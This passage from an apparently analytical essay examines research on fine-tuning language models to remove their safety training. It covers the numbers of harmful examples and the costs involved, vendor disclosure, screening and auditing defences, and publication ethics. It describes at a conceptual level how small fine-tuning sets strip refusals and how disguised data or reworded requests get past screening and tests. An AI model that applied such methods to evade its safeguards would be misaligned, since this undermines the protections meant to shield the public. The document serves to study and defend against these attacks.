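Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on comparing the directions in which different examples push a model's weights during training. Safety examples push along a few directions, while mathematics and code examples push along many, and the two often partly oppose each other. A training step that improves the model's code can therefore undo a little of its safety training, even though the code has nothing to do with safety. They propose removing the opposing part of each step, and report that this preserves nearly all of the original safety. This result calls for some caution because they developed the method and did most of the testing themselves.

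Fine-tuning can also accidentally change a model's behavior in ways other than weakening its refusals. When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 15 hostile examples about Hillary Clinton mixed with more than 2,200 ordinary ones, the share of its answers about her that were negative rose from 5% to 30%. With 30 hostile examples, it reached 100%. These figures come from a test of only 20 questions. A company that trains a model on its users' conversations could easily collect a few dozen such examples without noticing.

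Not every harmless dataset weakens safety training. The thousand ordinary instructions, for example, barely affected GPT-4. But in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in their own experiments that entirely benign examples can weaken it. They also found that the results of both attacks and defences depend heavily on the model.

### What the researchers told the vendors

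A vendor that hears about a weakness before the public does has a chance to fix it first. The four papers contain little information about whether this happened.

| Study | Service tested | Vendor notified | Notice before publication | What the vendor changed | Did a later study find the weakness open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated; discussions were continuing | Yes. Pelrine and colleagues again altered GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples |
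| Zhan and colleagues | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI, which collaborated on the work | Not stated | Filtered some harmful prompts | Partly. Pelrine and colleagues found this dataset blocked but other attacks open |
| Pelrine and colleagues | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Broadly. Murphy and colleagues altered GPT-4 and newer models, by a different method |
| Murphy and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic through Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

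Someone may have warned the vendor even where the table has a gap. OpenAI gave free use of its API both to Qi and colleagues and to Pelrine and colleagues, so it presumably knew that some such research was under way. But none of the papers gives a date for a warning, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had a week or several months to respond.

Zhan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a warning led to a change. They told OpenAI what they had found, and when they repeated the procedure, OpenAI had started to filter some harmful prompts. Their own training examples still passed, but Pelrine and colleagues report that OpenAI's filter flagged and blocked those same examples. Each team describes the filter only as it was at the time of writing, and OpenAI most likely tightened it between the two tests.

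OpenAI had blocked a known dataset but had not fixed the underlying weakness. Pelrine and colleagues removed safeguards from the same model with different data, and found that as few as 15 harmful examples were enough to produce some targeted kinds of misbehaviour. The block would have stopped people from repeating the published experiment exactly, but not anyone who understood it well enough to adapt it. Many would-be misusers are probably in the first group, so the block had some value, but the warning led to only a modest improvement in safety.

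### What a vendor can check, and what it costs customers

Screening the uploaded data is the most obvious defence, but its success depends on how strict the vendor is willing to be. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data flagged none. GPT-4 gave every example the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was available in 2023, at least for data this crude. Customers can also disguise what they are training a model to do, as researchers have done to get past both data screening and tests of the finished model.

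Stricter screening wrongly rejects more customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose job OpenAI had rejected as unsafe insisted that the data was clean and complied with every policy, and complained that OpenAI gave no explanation. Another objected to paying to prepare a dataset only to have OpenAI block it a month later. These complaints are unverified and come from people with an interest in the outcome, and explaining each rejection in detail would help people get round the filter. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that screening also reduces privacy, because the vendor has to inspect everything its customers upload.

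A vendor can instead add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without them. With the ten obedience examples, adding safety examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. The reduction was smaller with the Alpaca dataset, from 31.8% to about 20% at best. The rate did not return to its level before fine-tuning in any of these cases.

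Many defences of this sort amount to minimising a weighted sum:

total loss = α × safety loss + (1 − α) × task loss

The vendor chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the refusals get relative to the customer's task. Zhang and colleagues found that the best value for one task could work poorly for another, so a vendor that applies a single setting to everyone will protect some models too little and degrade others. Four existing defences they tested also weakened as training continued. After the longest training on code, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 25.0% to 38.5% of harmful requests with these defences, compared with 45.0% with no defence.

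Tests after training can catch a loss of safety whatever caused it, including an accident. On its Azure service, Microsoft screens the training data first. If it finds harmful content above a set level, it cancels the job and does not charge the customer. Otherwise, it tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI states in *Safety checks* that it runs checks on its own models, including all fine-tuned ones.

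The tests have to be thorough, though. The GPT-4 model that scored 3.5% on plain requests and 80.8% on reworded ones would easily have passed a test that used only plain requests. Results can also vary for minor reasons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and found that safety results were inconsistent when training and testing differed in small, supposedly unimportant ways. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on their earlier dataset, with the same settings, failed OpenAI's tests after previously passing them. According to a reply, OpenAI then released an update to stop this happening again.

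In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) combined both kinds of check in an auditing agent, an AI system that examines the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, then gives the job a risk score before the customer can use the result. They tested it on eight strong attacks and report that it can detect harmful fine-tuning. The approach is promising because the agent can compare how the two models behave, so it doesn't rely on the data looking suspicious. A vendor would still have to decide what score is high enough to turn a customer away.

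Filters on a model's replies are a last technical check that does not depend on the model's own refusals. They may also block legitimate text, such as the output of a model that a company has fine-tuned to recognise abuse or summarise medical records. The models that Murphy and colleagues altered returned detailed harmful answers through the vendors' own APIs, so any filtering in place evidently failed to block those answers.

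Finally, a vendor can act against the customer. OpenAI may block an individual user over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it can cut off an organisation that repeatedly breaks OpenAI's policies. It also expects business customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. This shifts part of the policing to companies that may have done nothing wrong, but cutting off access gives the vendor a remedy when every other check has failed.

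Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. A vendor would therefore have to run several defences at once, which together would reject some honest customers' jobs, weaken their models and reduce their privacy.

### Withdrawing the service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to all customers. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it extended this to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI also says on its *Deprecations* page that existing fine-tuned models will keep working until it retires their base models.

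Customers already had few models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer listed only versions of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI now advises developers to migrate to GPT-6, so the models still open to fine-tuning are well behind its best. Whatever OpenAI's reason, keeping the newest models off the service may have limited misuse more than any filter did.

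A safety motive for the closure is possible, but nothing OpenAI told its customers in these notices supports it, so it would be a mistake to credit the removal demonstrations. One customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and fine-tuning is also less necessary when newer models follow instructions better.

Other vendors appear to still offer fine-tuning. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported in a company blog post that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This is a third party's account, and it does not specify which models are available or what checks apply. Microsoft's undated Azure documentation describes the two rounds of checks above.

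The closure hurts customers who depend on fine-tuning. One of them, writing in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and says that instructions alone do not keep a personality consistent. Some of these customers will presumably move to open-weight models, for which, as Tessl notes, techniques such as LoRA remain available. Closing a fine-tuning service makes that vendor's service safer, but it may move some of the activity to where nobody can supervise it.

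Qi and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Their results support this on the ease of removing refusals, since it took fewer examples to remove them from GPT-3.5 Turbo than from Llama 2-Chat. However, OpenAI could tighten its checks or withdraw the service, whereas Meta could not recall the copies of Llama 2-Chat that people had already downloaded. The same fine-tuning will work on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them.

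## What the published cost figures measure

Most of the removal demonstrations were published with a cost figure. Lermen and colleagues reported spending less than $200 on each model, Qi and colleagues reported less than $0.20, and AI policy papers still cited both figures in 2026. The figures appear to be honestly reported, but they measure different things, and none is what a newcomer would have to spend.

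### What each sum covers

*unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) describes the summer project that produced BadLlama and puts the cost of removing the refusals at about $160 in one place and under $200 in another. The BadLlama paper kept the higher figure and explained that the researchers had counted GPU-hours (an hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train models) and priced each at $1.50, while other teams calculated their costs differently.

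| Model altered | Published cost | Source | What the sum covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | About $160; under $200 | *unRLHF* and *BadLlama* | GPU time for training | Data, evaluation, failed attempts, pay |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | Under $200 each | Lermen and colleagues | GPU rent and apparently the training data | Evaluation, pay |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | Qi and colleagues | Apparently OpenAI's charge for training on ten examples | Writing the examples, evaluation, pay |
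| Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50; $0 on a free service | Volkov | 5 minutes of GPU time, or 30 on the free service | Data from earlier projects, evaluation, pay |
| Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 | Volkov | 45 minutes of GPU time | Data from earlier projects, evaluation, pay |

Lermen and colleagues write that their $200 figure "includes the rent costs of the GPU", which suggests that it also covers something else, most likely generating their synthetic training data.

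BadLlama's $200 figure shows how much a published cost can omit. The project took a summer. The team first tried a method that cost about $50 on a smaller model, but switched to another because the results were erratic. The researchers thank one person for helping to generate data and another for coordinating the human evaluation. Their three contractors made about 7,000 judgements in total if each saw every answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, supported the work with its computing cluster, so the $200 may be the market price of the computing rather than an amount anyone paid.

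Some of these omissions are reasonable. A misuser has no need to hire contractors to measure refusals, so evaluation is a cost of doing research and not of removing safeguards. The failed attempts, the data and the working time are different, because a misuser would have to pay for those too, in money or in evenings. A simple formula separates the two kinds of cost:

total cost of altering n models = F + n × c

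The published figures roughly measure c, the cost of each training run, and leave out F, the one-off cost of finding a method that works and making the data. The BadLlama team (Gade and colleagues) had already paid F, so altering another model of the same size would have cost them under $200. Anyone else had to pay F first, since the team released neither its data nor its method. Once somebody has altered a model, however, sharing the result costs practically nothing. Volkov notes that the changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copy of the model. So the first person to do this probably spent more than $200, and everyone who downloaded the result spent far less.

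Only one of the published figures seems to come with a count of working hours, and that count is second-hand. In the April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that Nexairi summarised, the computing cost less than $500. *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically drafted summary on the developer site dev.to, adds that the job took one tester about ten hours and cut refusals from 100% to 5%. An automated draft is a weak source, but if the hours are right, the tester's time at $50 an hour would have cost as much as the computing. Someone without the tester's experience would probably have needed longer.

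Running an altered model also costs money. If a misuser rented a single GPU at $1.50 an hour to run BadLlama, the cost of running it would match the cost of altering it after about 133 hours, which is less than a week of continuous use.

### Two hundred dollars against half a million

The BadLlama paper compares its $200 with what Meta spent on pre-training. At the same rental price, the arithmetic is:

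$200 ÷ $1.50 per GPU-hour ≈ 133 GPU-hours

368,640 GPU-hours × $1.50 = $552,960

$552,960 ÷ $200 ≈ 2,765

Pre-training the 13-billion-parameter model thus cost about 2,765 times as much as removing its refusals. Gade and colleagues also give a larger sum, $4,967,424, which would raise the ratio to nearly 25,000. They correctly label it as the cost of the whole Llama 2 family, which took 3,311,616 GPU-hours to pre-train. More than half of those hours went into the 70-billion-parameter model, which someone altering the 13-billion-parameter model does not need. The cost of pre-training the 13-billion-parameter model alone is the right one to compare with BadLlama's, although the larger sum comes first in the paper and is easier to remember.

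Both sums also depend on the assumed rental price. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, estimated that renting the computing power to pre-train the 70-billion-parameter model would cost $3 million to $6 million. They started from Meta's figure of 1,720,320 GPU-hours but assumed $15 to $25 an hour for a server with eight GPUs, or about $1.90 to $3.10 for each GPU. At BadLlama's $1.50, the same hours would cost $2.6 million. Ratios like these are accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough for the argument, but "2,765" looks more exact than it is.

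A bigger difficulty is that the $200 of fine-tuning removed the safety training, not the pre-training, and Meta has not said what the safety training cost. It clearly cost much more than $200, since Meta's reward models drew on about a million human comparisons. Gade and colleagues say that Meta hired over 350 people for the first step of safety training alone, although Touvron and colleagues say that a group of that size probed the models for failures. These papers don't give enough information to calculate how many dollars of safety training each dollar of fine-tuning removed.

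The comparison with pre-training measures how much a misuser saves by altering Meta's model instead of building one. Gade and colleagues use it to show how much depends on a developer's decision to release weights. It probably overstates the saving, because a misuser who couldn't alter Llama 2-Chat is unlikely to have spent half a million dollars on pre-training. Meta had also published the base model, which had no safety training to remove and only needed to learn to follow instructions. Volkov cites Alpaca, a Stanford project that taught this to an earlier 7-billion-parameter Llama in 24 GPU-hours, which would cost $36 at BadLlama's hourly GPU price. Gade said in an online discussion that he found BadLlama more helpful and pleasanter to talk to than an uncensored model trained from the base version, though he had tried the other model only a handful of times. If he was right, removing Llama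 2-Chat's refusals gave a misuser a better assistant than training the base model would have, but the misuser could still have made an uncensored assistant from the base model.

### From $200 to under $2.50

In a short summary for an AI safety course, Volkov described his progress as a fall from "tens of GPU-hours and $200 to 30min and $0". The latter figures are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which he altered on a free online service. His fastest technique also took 30 minutes on the 70-billion-parameter model, but on a more powerful GPU that a user would normally have to rent. A reader who knows both results could easily conclude that altering the larger model is also free. Even for the smaller model, $0 is only the user's cost, because the company behind the free service pays for the hardware.

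His figure for the large model, under $2.50, is a better comparison, and it is less than an eightieth of $200. The cost did fall, but it is hard to say why.

Part of the drop from $200 to $2.50 comes from how the costs were calculated. The $200 was an upper limit, and Volkov learned privately that BadLlama had taken "tens of hours", which at $1.50 an hour means less than $150 and perhaps much less. His own limit of $2.50 for 45 minutes allows for a GPU price of up to $3.33 an hour, more than double BadLlama's. Comparing hours instead of dollars removes this difference in prices. The time fell by a factor of almost 180 if BadLlama used the full 133 hours that $200 would buy, or by a factor of 40 if it used 30 hours.

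The data also changed. BadLlama's training set held about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, which Volkov calls low-quality. He had that set and a better one of about 5,000 pairs from the work on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so he did not have to pay for making either. He also used more efficient training software. Gade and colleagues say they trained BadLlama without LoRA or any similar technique, while Volkov says they used one. Without knowing which account is right, readers cannot work out how much of the saving came from better methods.

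Removing safety training was already this cheap in 2023. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on their 100 examples in one GPU-hour, which costs $1.50 at BadLlama's hourly rate, and they used models of the same size in the same month as BadLlama. The differences in cost seem to depend at least as much on how many examples a team used as on the year.

Volkov also describes a longer trend, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He estimated the 2022 figure by scaling Alpaca's 24 hours in proportion to a 65-billion-parameter model, which gives a little over 200. Alpaca's training taught a model to follow instructions and had no refusals to undo, so the estimate doesn't measure the removal of safety training. Volkov's own reference list also dates Alpaca to 2023. The trend therefore has only two measured points, and they are for different models.

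Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025, but the sum reported for Kimi K2.5 in 2026, under $500, is the highest of the published figures. This doesn't refute his forecast, because Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model he tested, and altering an 8-billion-parameter model may well have become cheaper still. However, new figures won't necessarily be lower than earlier ones. Volkov points out that models of a given ability keep getting smaller, which lowers the cost of altering them, while the most capable open-weight models keep growing, which raises the cost of altering the best one available.

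The fall from $200 to $2.50 changes little for policy, because $200 would already have deterred very few people who seriously wanted an uncensored model.

### A price as an argument

Gade has said that he at first wanted to report only that safety training could be removed, but he published the cost because he decided it "probably adds a bunch to the argument" while revealing little about the method. He had been fairly sure from the start that fine-tuning would work to some degree but did not know what resources it would take, so he saw the cost as the main finding.

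It surprised other specialists too. In Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, the author recalls expecting that getting around Llama 2-Chat's safeguards would take a few months of research, and calls that expectation "a little naive". If people who worked on such models misjudged the effort, legislators are unlikely to have estimated it more accurately.

A price is easier to use in a legislature than a refusal rate. A listener can compare $200 with the cost of a phone without knowing what RefusalBench is or how anyone counted refusals. The time taken has the same appeal, as with a 2026 press test that needed under ten minutes. Outsiders can also check a price, at least partly, because anyone can look up what a GPU costs to rent. But BadLlama's figure also depends on how many hours the training took, which outsiders cannot confirm without building a similar dataset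 and method themselves.

None of this proves that including a price changes readers' minds. Gade's "probably" is a guess, and none of the works that published these figures includes a test of how readers respond to them. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing one group of legislative staff the finding with the price and another the finding without it, then asking both how worried they are.

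People also drop the conditions attached to a price when they repeat it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Lermen and colleagues used under $200 "of compute", a narrower description than their own. DailyAI's *Could releasing LLM weights lead to the next pandemic?* reports that removing Llama 2's guardrails cost around $220. The article combines two sums that Gopal and colleagues reported separately: $200 for fine-tuning Spicyboros, an uncensored derivative that other developers had made, and about $20 for their own further training on virology papers, which had no apparent effect on the model's performance. These slips are small and would not change anyone's view of the risk, but a researcher who wants readers to know what a figure leaves out should say so in the same sentence as the figure.

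People can use the same kind of figure to argue for opposite policies. Gade, Ladish and Lermen used theirs to argue against publishing model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the $0.20 from Qi and colleagues to argue against restricting open weights, on the grounds that closed models with fine-tuning services have the same weakness, which such restrictions would not fix. That was a fair point about 2023. But OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service, so new customers can no longer repeat what Qi and colleagues did for $0.20, while anyone can still alter a copy of Llama 2-Chat for $200.

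The main weakness of these figures as evidence is that they measure the cost of removing refusals, not the harm that might follow. "Less than $200" is the cost of getting a model to discuss a weapon or a cyber attack, though it can be misread as the cost of the weapon or attack itself.

Gopal and colleagues came closest to testing what such a model adds. They gave 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, both the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and the version of Spicyboros with the extra training. The participants had one to three hours to play a bioterrorist trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and could also search the web. All but one found the altered model much more helpful. None obtained enough information to get the virus, although one came very close. The altered model's output also included made-up facts and references, which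 wasted considerable time for the participants.

The researchers themselves could get the model to lead them through the easiest route in 30 minutes, but only by recognising and ignoring its mistakes, which a novice would struggle to do. Even a complete plan would have left the laboratory work, which several participants concluded would require suitable skills. Nobody in the experiment worked with the web alone, so it cannot show how much of the progress was due to the $200. It does suggest that refusals are a tiny part of the obstacles to a biological attack, which are mostly skill, equipment, time and the risk of arrest.

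The price is a better guide to the cost of misuse that consists mainly of writing. Gade thought the most likely use of models at the time was to run phishing or propaganda campaigns at scale, where a cooperative model can do a much larger share of the task. A fraudster still has to reach victims and collect their money, but the price of the model is much closer to the cost of the crime.

### What a price tells a misuser

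If a price can persuade a legislator that removal is easy, it might also persuade a misuser that it is worth trying. Someone deciding whether to try is roughly asking whether

p × b > c + e

where p is the chance that the attempt works, b is what an uncensored model is worth to them, c is the cost in money and e is the effort. Any successful demonstration raises the reader's estimate of p. A published price lowers the estimate of c if the reader had expected it to be higher.

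For determined groups, c hardly matters. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about highly motivated malicious actors, who would presumably have risked a few hundred dollars to find out for themselves. People with no technical skill face a large e, which a low price does not reduce. A low price might sway only people who have the skill to fine-tune a model and a mild interest in misusing one, but had assumed that the job would cost thousands. There are probably few such people, though there may be some.

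In 2023, misusers had a free alternative. According to Gopal and colleagues, other developers made and shared uncensored versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 within two days of its release. Only a misuser who wanted something better than these had any reason to spend $200, so most misusers can't have learned much of use from the published price.

A price reveals a little about the method, though Gade was right that it does not reveal which one the team used. A skilled reader can infer from a limit of 133 GPU-hours that the job needs neither a large cluster nor a major research programme. That would have corrected the Interconnects author's expectation of a few months' research, and it would correct the same expectation in a misuser with a similar background.

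Misusers may learn more from a published price when a powerful open-weight model is new, nobody has yet shared an uncensored version, and most people assume the model is too large for them to fine-tune. Volkov says that a high-quality uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 appeared 20 days after Meta released the model. During a gap like that, misusers have no free uncensored version to download, but they can learn from a figure such as the $500 for Kimi K2.5 that making one is affordable. A government deciding how to treat the model also most needs to know the price then, because it may otherwise mistake the model's size for a safeguard.

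## When publishing an attack helps more than it harms

Scholars considered the dangers of publishing true information long before anyone fine-tuned Llama 2. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Three of the types of hazard Bostrom describes apply here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in a removal demonstration, the training examples and the altered weights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Bostrom adds that showing that something is possible can make it more likely that others will replicate it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an adversary has to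 search for an effective one, and a well-publicised warning can shorten the search.

A team that keeps its training data private therefore deals with the data hazard but not the other two. Once people know that a little fine-tuning removes refusals, a competent engineer can probably work out the rest. If few people had noticed the idea, the team also can't dismiss the risk by saying the idea was already public.

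Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers and these are often greater. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He doesn't estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so his list of them is not enough to decide whether a particular team should publish.

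### Attackers, defenders and fixes

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on what each group would have known anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. If attackers would soon have found the result themselves, publication gives them little. The answer also depends on whether each group can apply the result, and on whether a fix exists and reaches the people who need it.

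Attackers in 2023 already had much of what the removal demonstrations described, because other developers had shared uncensored Llama 2 models. Attackers and defenders also need different parts of a paper. An attacker needs a working method and suitable data, whereas a legislator needs to know only that fine-tuning removes safety training and roughly what it costs. A team can therefore publish most of what defenders can use while leaving out much of what attackers want.

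Researchers do not always give defenders anything to act on. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents for offensive hacking. Researchers released their code or prompts with half of the papers, but in only 8 did they take a specific step such as disclosing a vulnerability, restricting access or giving defenders advice tailored to language models. Those who released materials acknowledged the potential for misuse more often than those who withheld them (70% against 44%), but each group took such steps in only 4 of its 27 papers. Attack agents differ from fine-tuning, but the survey is a reason not to assume that an alarming paper also helps defenders.

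### Why security researchers wait before publishing

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, popularised a fixed deadline. Its *90+30 policy* gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it.

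This arrangement suits software because the vendor can write a patch during the delay. Publishing before there is a patch would mainly help attackers. Once there is one, users can protect themselves by installing it, and the flaw remains on fewer and fewer systems for attackers to exploit. The deadline also gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

Project Zero has also tried announcing only which product has a flaw and when the team reported it, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). This gives an attacker very little help, but an equally brief announcement that someone had fine-tuned away a model's refusals would reveal the main idea of the attack.

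The 90-day waiting period works only if attackers are slow, which AI has made less likely. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand lists four assumptions behind it: nobody else has found the flaw, anyone who does will take their time, the vendor has a head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. Anand reported one flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to build a working attack from a published patch in half an hour.

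Project Zero changed its policy in November 2026. It will now publish bugs after 90 days even if the vendor has not released a patch, and will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that its models find, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. There is no agreed standard, and OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the company's timelines open-ended by default.

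Shorter deadlines alone do not produce faster patches. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers may burn out and give up. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the others had presumably been reported too recently for anyone to have acted on them, but even in software, disclosed flaws can far outnumber patched ones.

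### When nobody can patch the weights

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that what works for software also works for AI research. One of their comparisons is with master-keyed locks, which a single key can open throughout a building. Unlike software, these locks can't be patched, so the building's owner has to replace the hardware, while a burglar who learns of a flaw can use it immediately.

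A further problem with released weights is that misusers have no reason to replace them with a safer version. The owner of a faulty lock wants a better one, but a misuser with a copy of Llama 2-Chat would have kept it even if Meta had released a version that was harder to alter. A commercial fine-tuning service is much closer to ordinary software, because the vendor can tighten its checks for every customer at once.

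*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats disclosure as especially risky when an attack works on open-weight models. It recommends considering whether the published information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. By that test, reporting a refusal rate mostly documents the weakness, while releasing a ready-made training set saves a misuser some work.

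Only someone who controls a later step can defend against the misuse of open weights. A developer can keep the next model's weights private or filter dangerous material out of its training data. A regulator can require tests or restrict releases. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) recommended that the US government collect evidence about risks and prepare to act on it, possibly by limiting access. It also cautioned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities.

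Hosting platforms can remove altered models or refuse to run them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies offering dedicated model hosting know which models they run, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. These measures can't stop people from running models on their own machines, but they could make uncensored derivatives harder to find and use for people who lack the skill to make their own.

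A delay before publication is therefore useful only if one of these defenders can use the time. Giving Meta 90 days would not have let it patch the copies of Llama 2-Chat already on other people's computers, but a warning a month before it decided whether to release its next model might have helped quite a lot. Project Zero still allows extra time in rare cases for hardware flaws, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, but the vendors could use that time to work on protections. With open weights, a long delay also means developers make more release decisions without the evidence.

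### Marginal risk, counted twice

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the added risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. To assess it, they identify a particular threat and who is behind it, and ask how much risk and what defences would exist without open models. They then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

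They applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the influenza exercise by Gopal and colleagues. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though this does not mean they were wrong.

The answer can vary greatly between kinds of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and there was evidence of real victims. Project Zero has since shortened its deadlines because language models help attackers, so the judgement about software flaws should be reassessed. However, Project Zero's announcement concerned language models generally, not just open ones.

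The same method can assess either the release of a model's weights or the publication of a demonstration that its safety training can be removed. Assessing a release means comparing a world with the model to a world without it. When a paper is about a model that is already public, people can download and fine-tune the weights whether or not the paper is published, so the only difference is whether they can read the paper.

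Suppose that people use an altered model to commit a large amount of fraud. The harm from releasing the original model is the fraud they could not have committed with other tools. The harm from publishing the paper is only the part of that fraud committed by people who would not otherwise have altered the model or downloaded an altered copy, and that part could be very small. A critic who blames the paper for everything an uncensored model can do is confusing the harm from the paper with the harm from the release.

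The comparison also changes as more papers appear. After one team has shown that fine-tuning removes refusals, misusers learn less from the next team's paper, and legislators probably do too. Each team can truthfully claim to have added almost no risk, even if the papers together have added a good deal. Developers can make the same claim about a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last. Kapoor and colleagues sensibly allow for different baselines, so a claim of "low marginal risk" means little until someone specifies the baseline.

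A critic might also call these demonstrations obvious, since anyone who understood fine-tuning could have predicted the result. If that is true, neither misusers nor anyone else learned anything from the papers. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly describe raising the alarm as redundant where the potential for misuse is already obvious. A critic who calls a paper trivial would therefore have trouble also calling it dangerous.

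Publishing an attack does the most good when hobbyists already know that fine-tuning easily removes refusals but legislators do not, and the most harm when developers and regulators already know but misusers do not. The early uncensored versions of small models suggest that hobbyists knew this about such models in 2023. However, the low cost reported in the papers surprised even some specialists, so it may have been news to both legislators and some misusers.

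### Weighing the two sides

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Researchers should publish if

Δd × A > Δm × H

where Δd is the added chance of a protective decision, A is the harm that the decision would avert, Δm is the added chance of misuse, and H is the harm that the misuse would do. "Added" means compared with not publishing. The formula keeps the chance of misuse separate from its severity, as Project Zero does in setting deadlines. The team argues that a severe flaw hurts users more, but that attackers are no likelier to find it.

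Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a paper adds one percentage point to the chance that a developer or regulator makes a decision that averts $100 million of harm, and two percentage points to the chance of a misuse that causes $20 million of harm.

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

0.02 × $20 million = $400,000

The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by $600,000, so the researchers should publish. Since all four inputs are uncertain, it helps to vary them one at a time.

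| Input (all figures invented) | Range | Net benefit at the low end | Net benefit at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a protective decision | 0.01% to 5% | −$390,000 | +$4,600,000 |
| Harm averted by the decision | $50 million to $200 million | +$100,000 | +$1,600,000 |
| Added chance of misuse | 0.1% to 4% | +$980,000 | +$200,000 |
| Harm done by the misuse | $10 million to $40 million | +$800,000 | +$200,000 |

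Only the added chance of a protective decision changes the answer when varied across its range. If it is below 0.4% and the other inputs are unchanged, the researchers should not publish. This is partly because that input has the widest range, which reflects the fact that a paper may sit unread among hundreds of others or may be the example that persuades a committee. The added chance of misuse varies less when uncensored models are already free to download. For a powerful new model with no uncensored version, the added chance of misuse should have a much wider range and could easily determine the answer.

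The overall scale of the harm matters less than one might expect. If a more capable model made both harms a hundred times larger, both sides of the inequality would grow by the same factor and the answer would not change. Rearranging the inequality shows what does matter:

Δd ÷ Δm > H ÷ A

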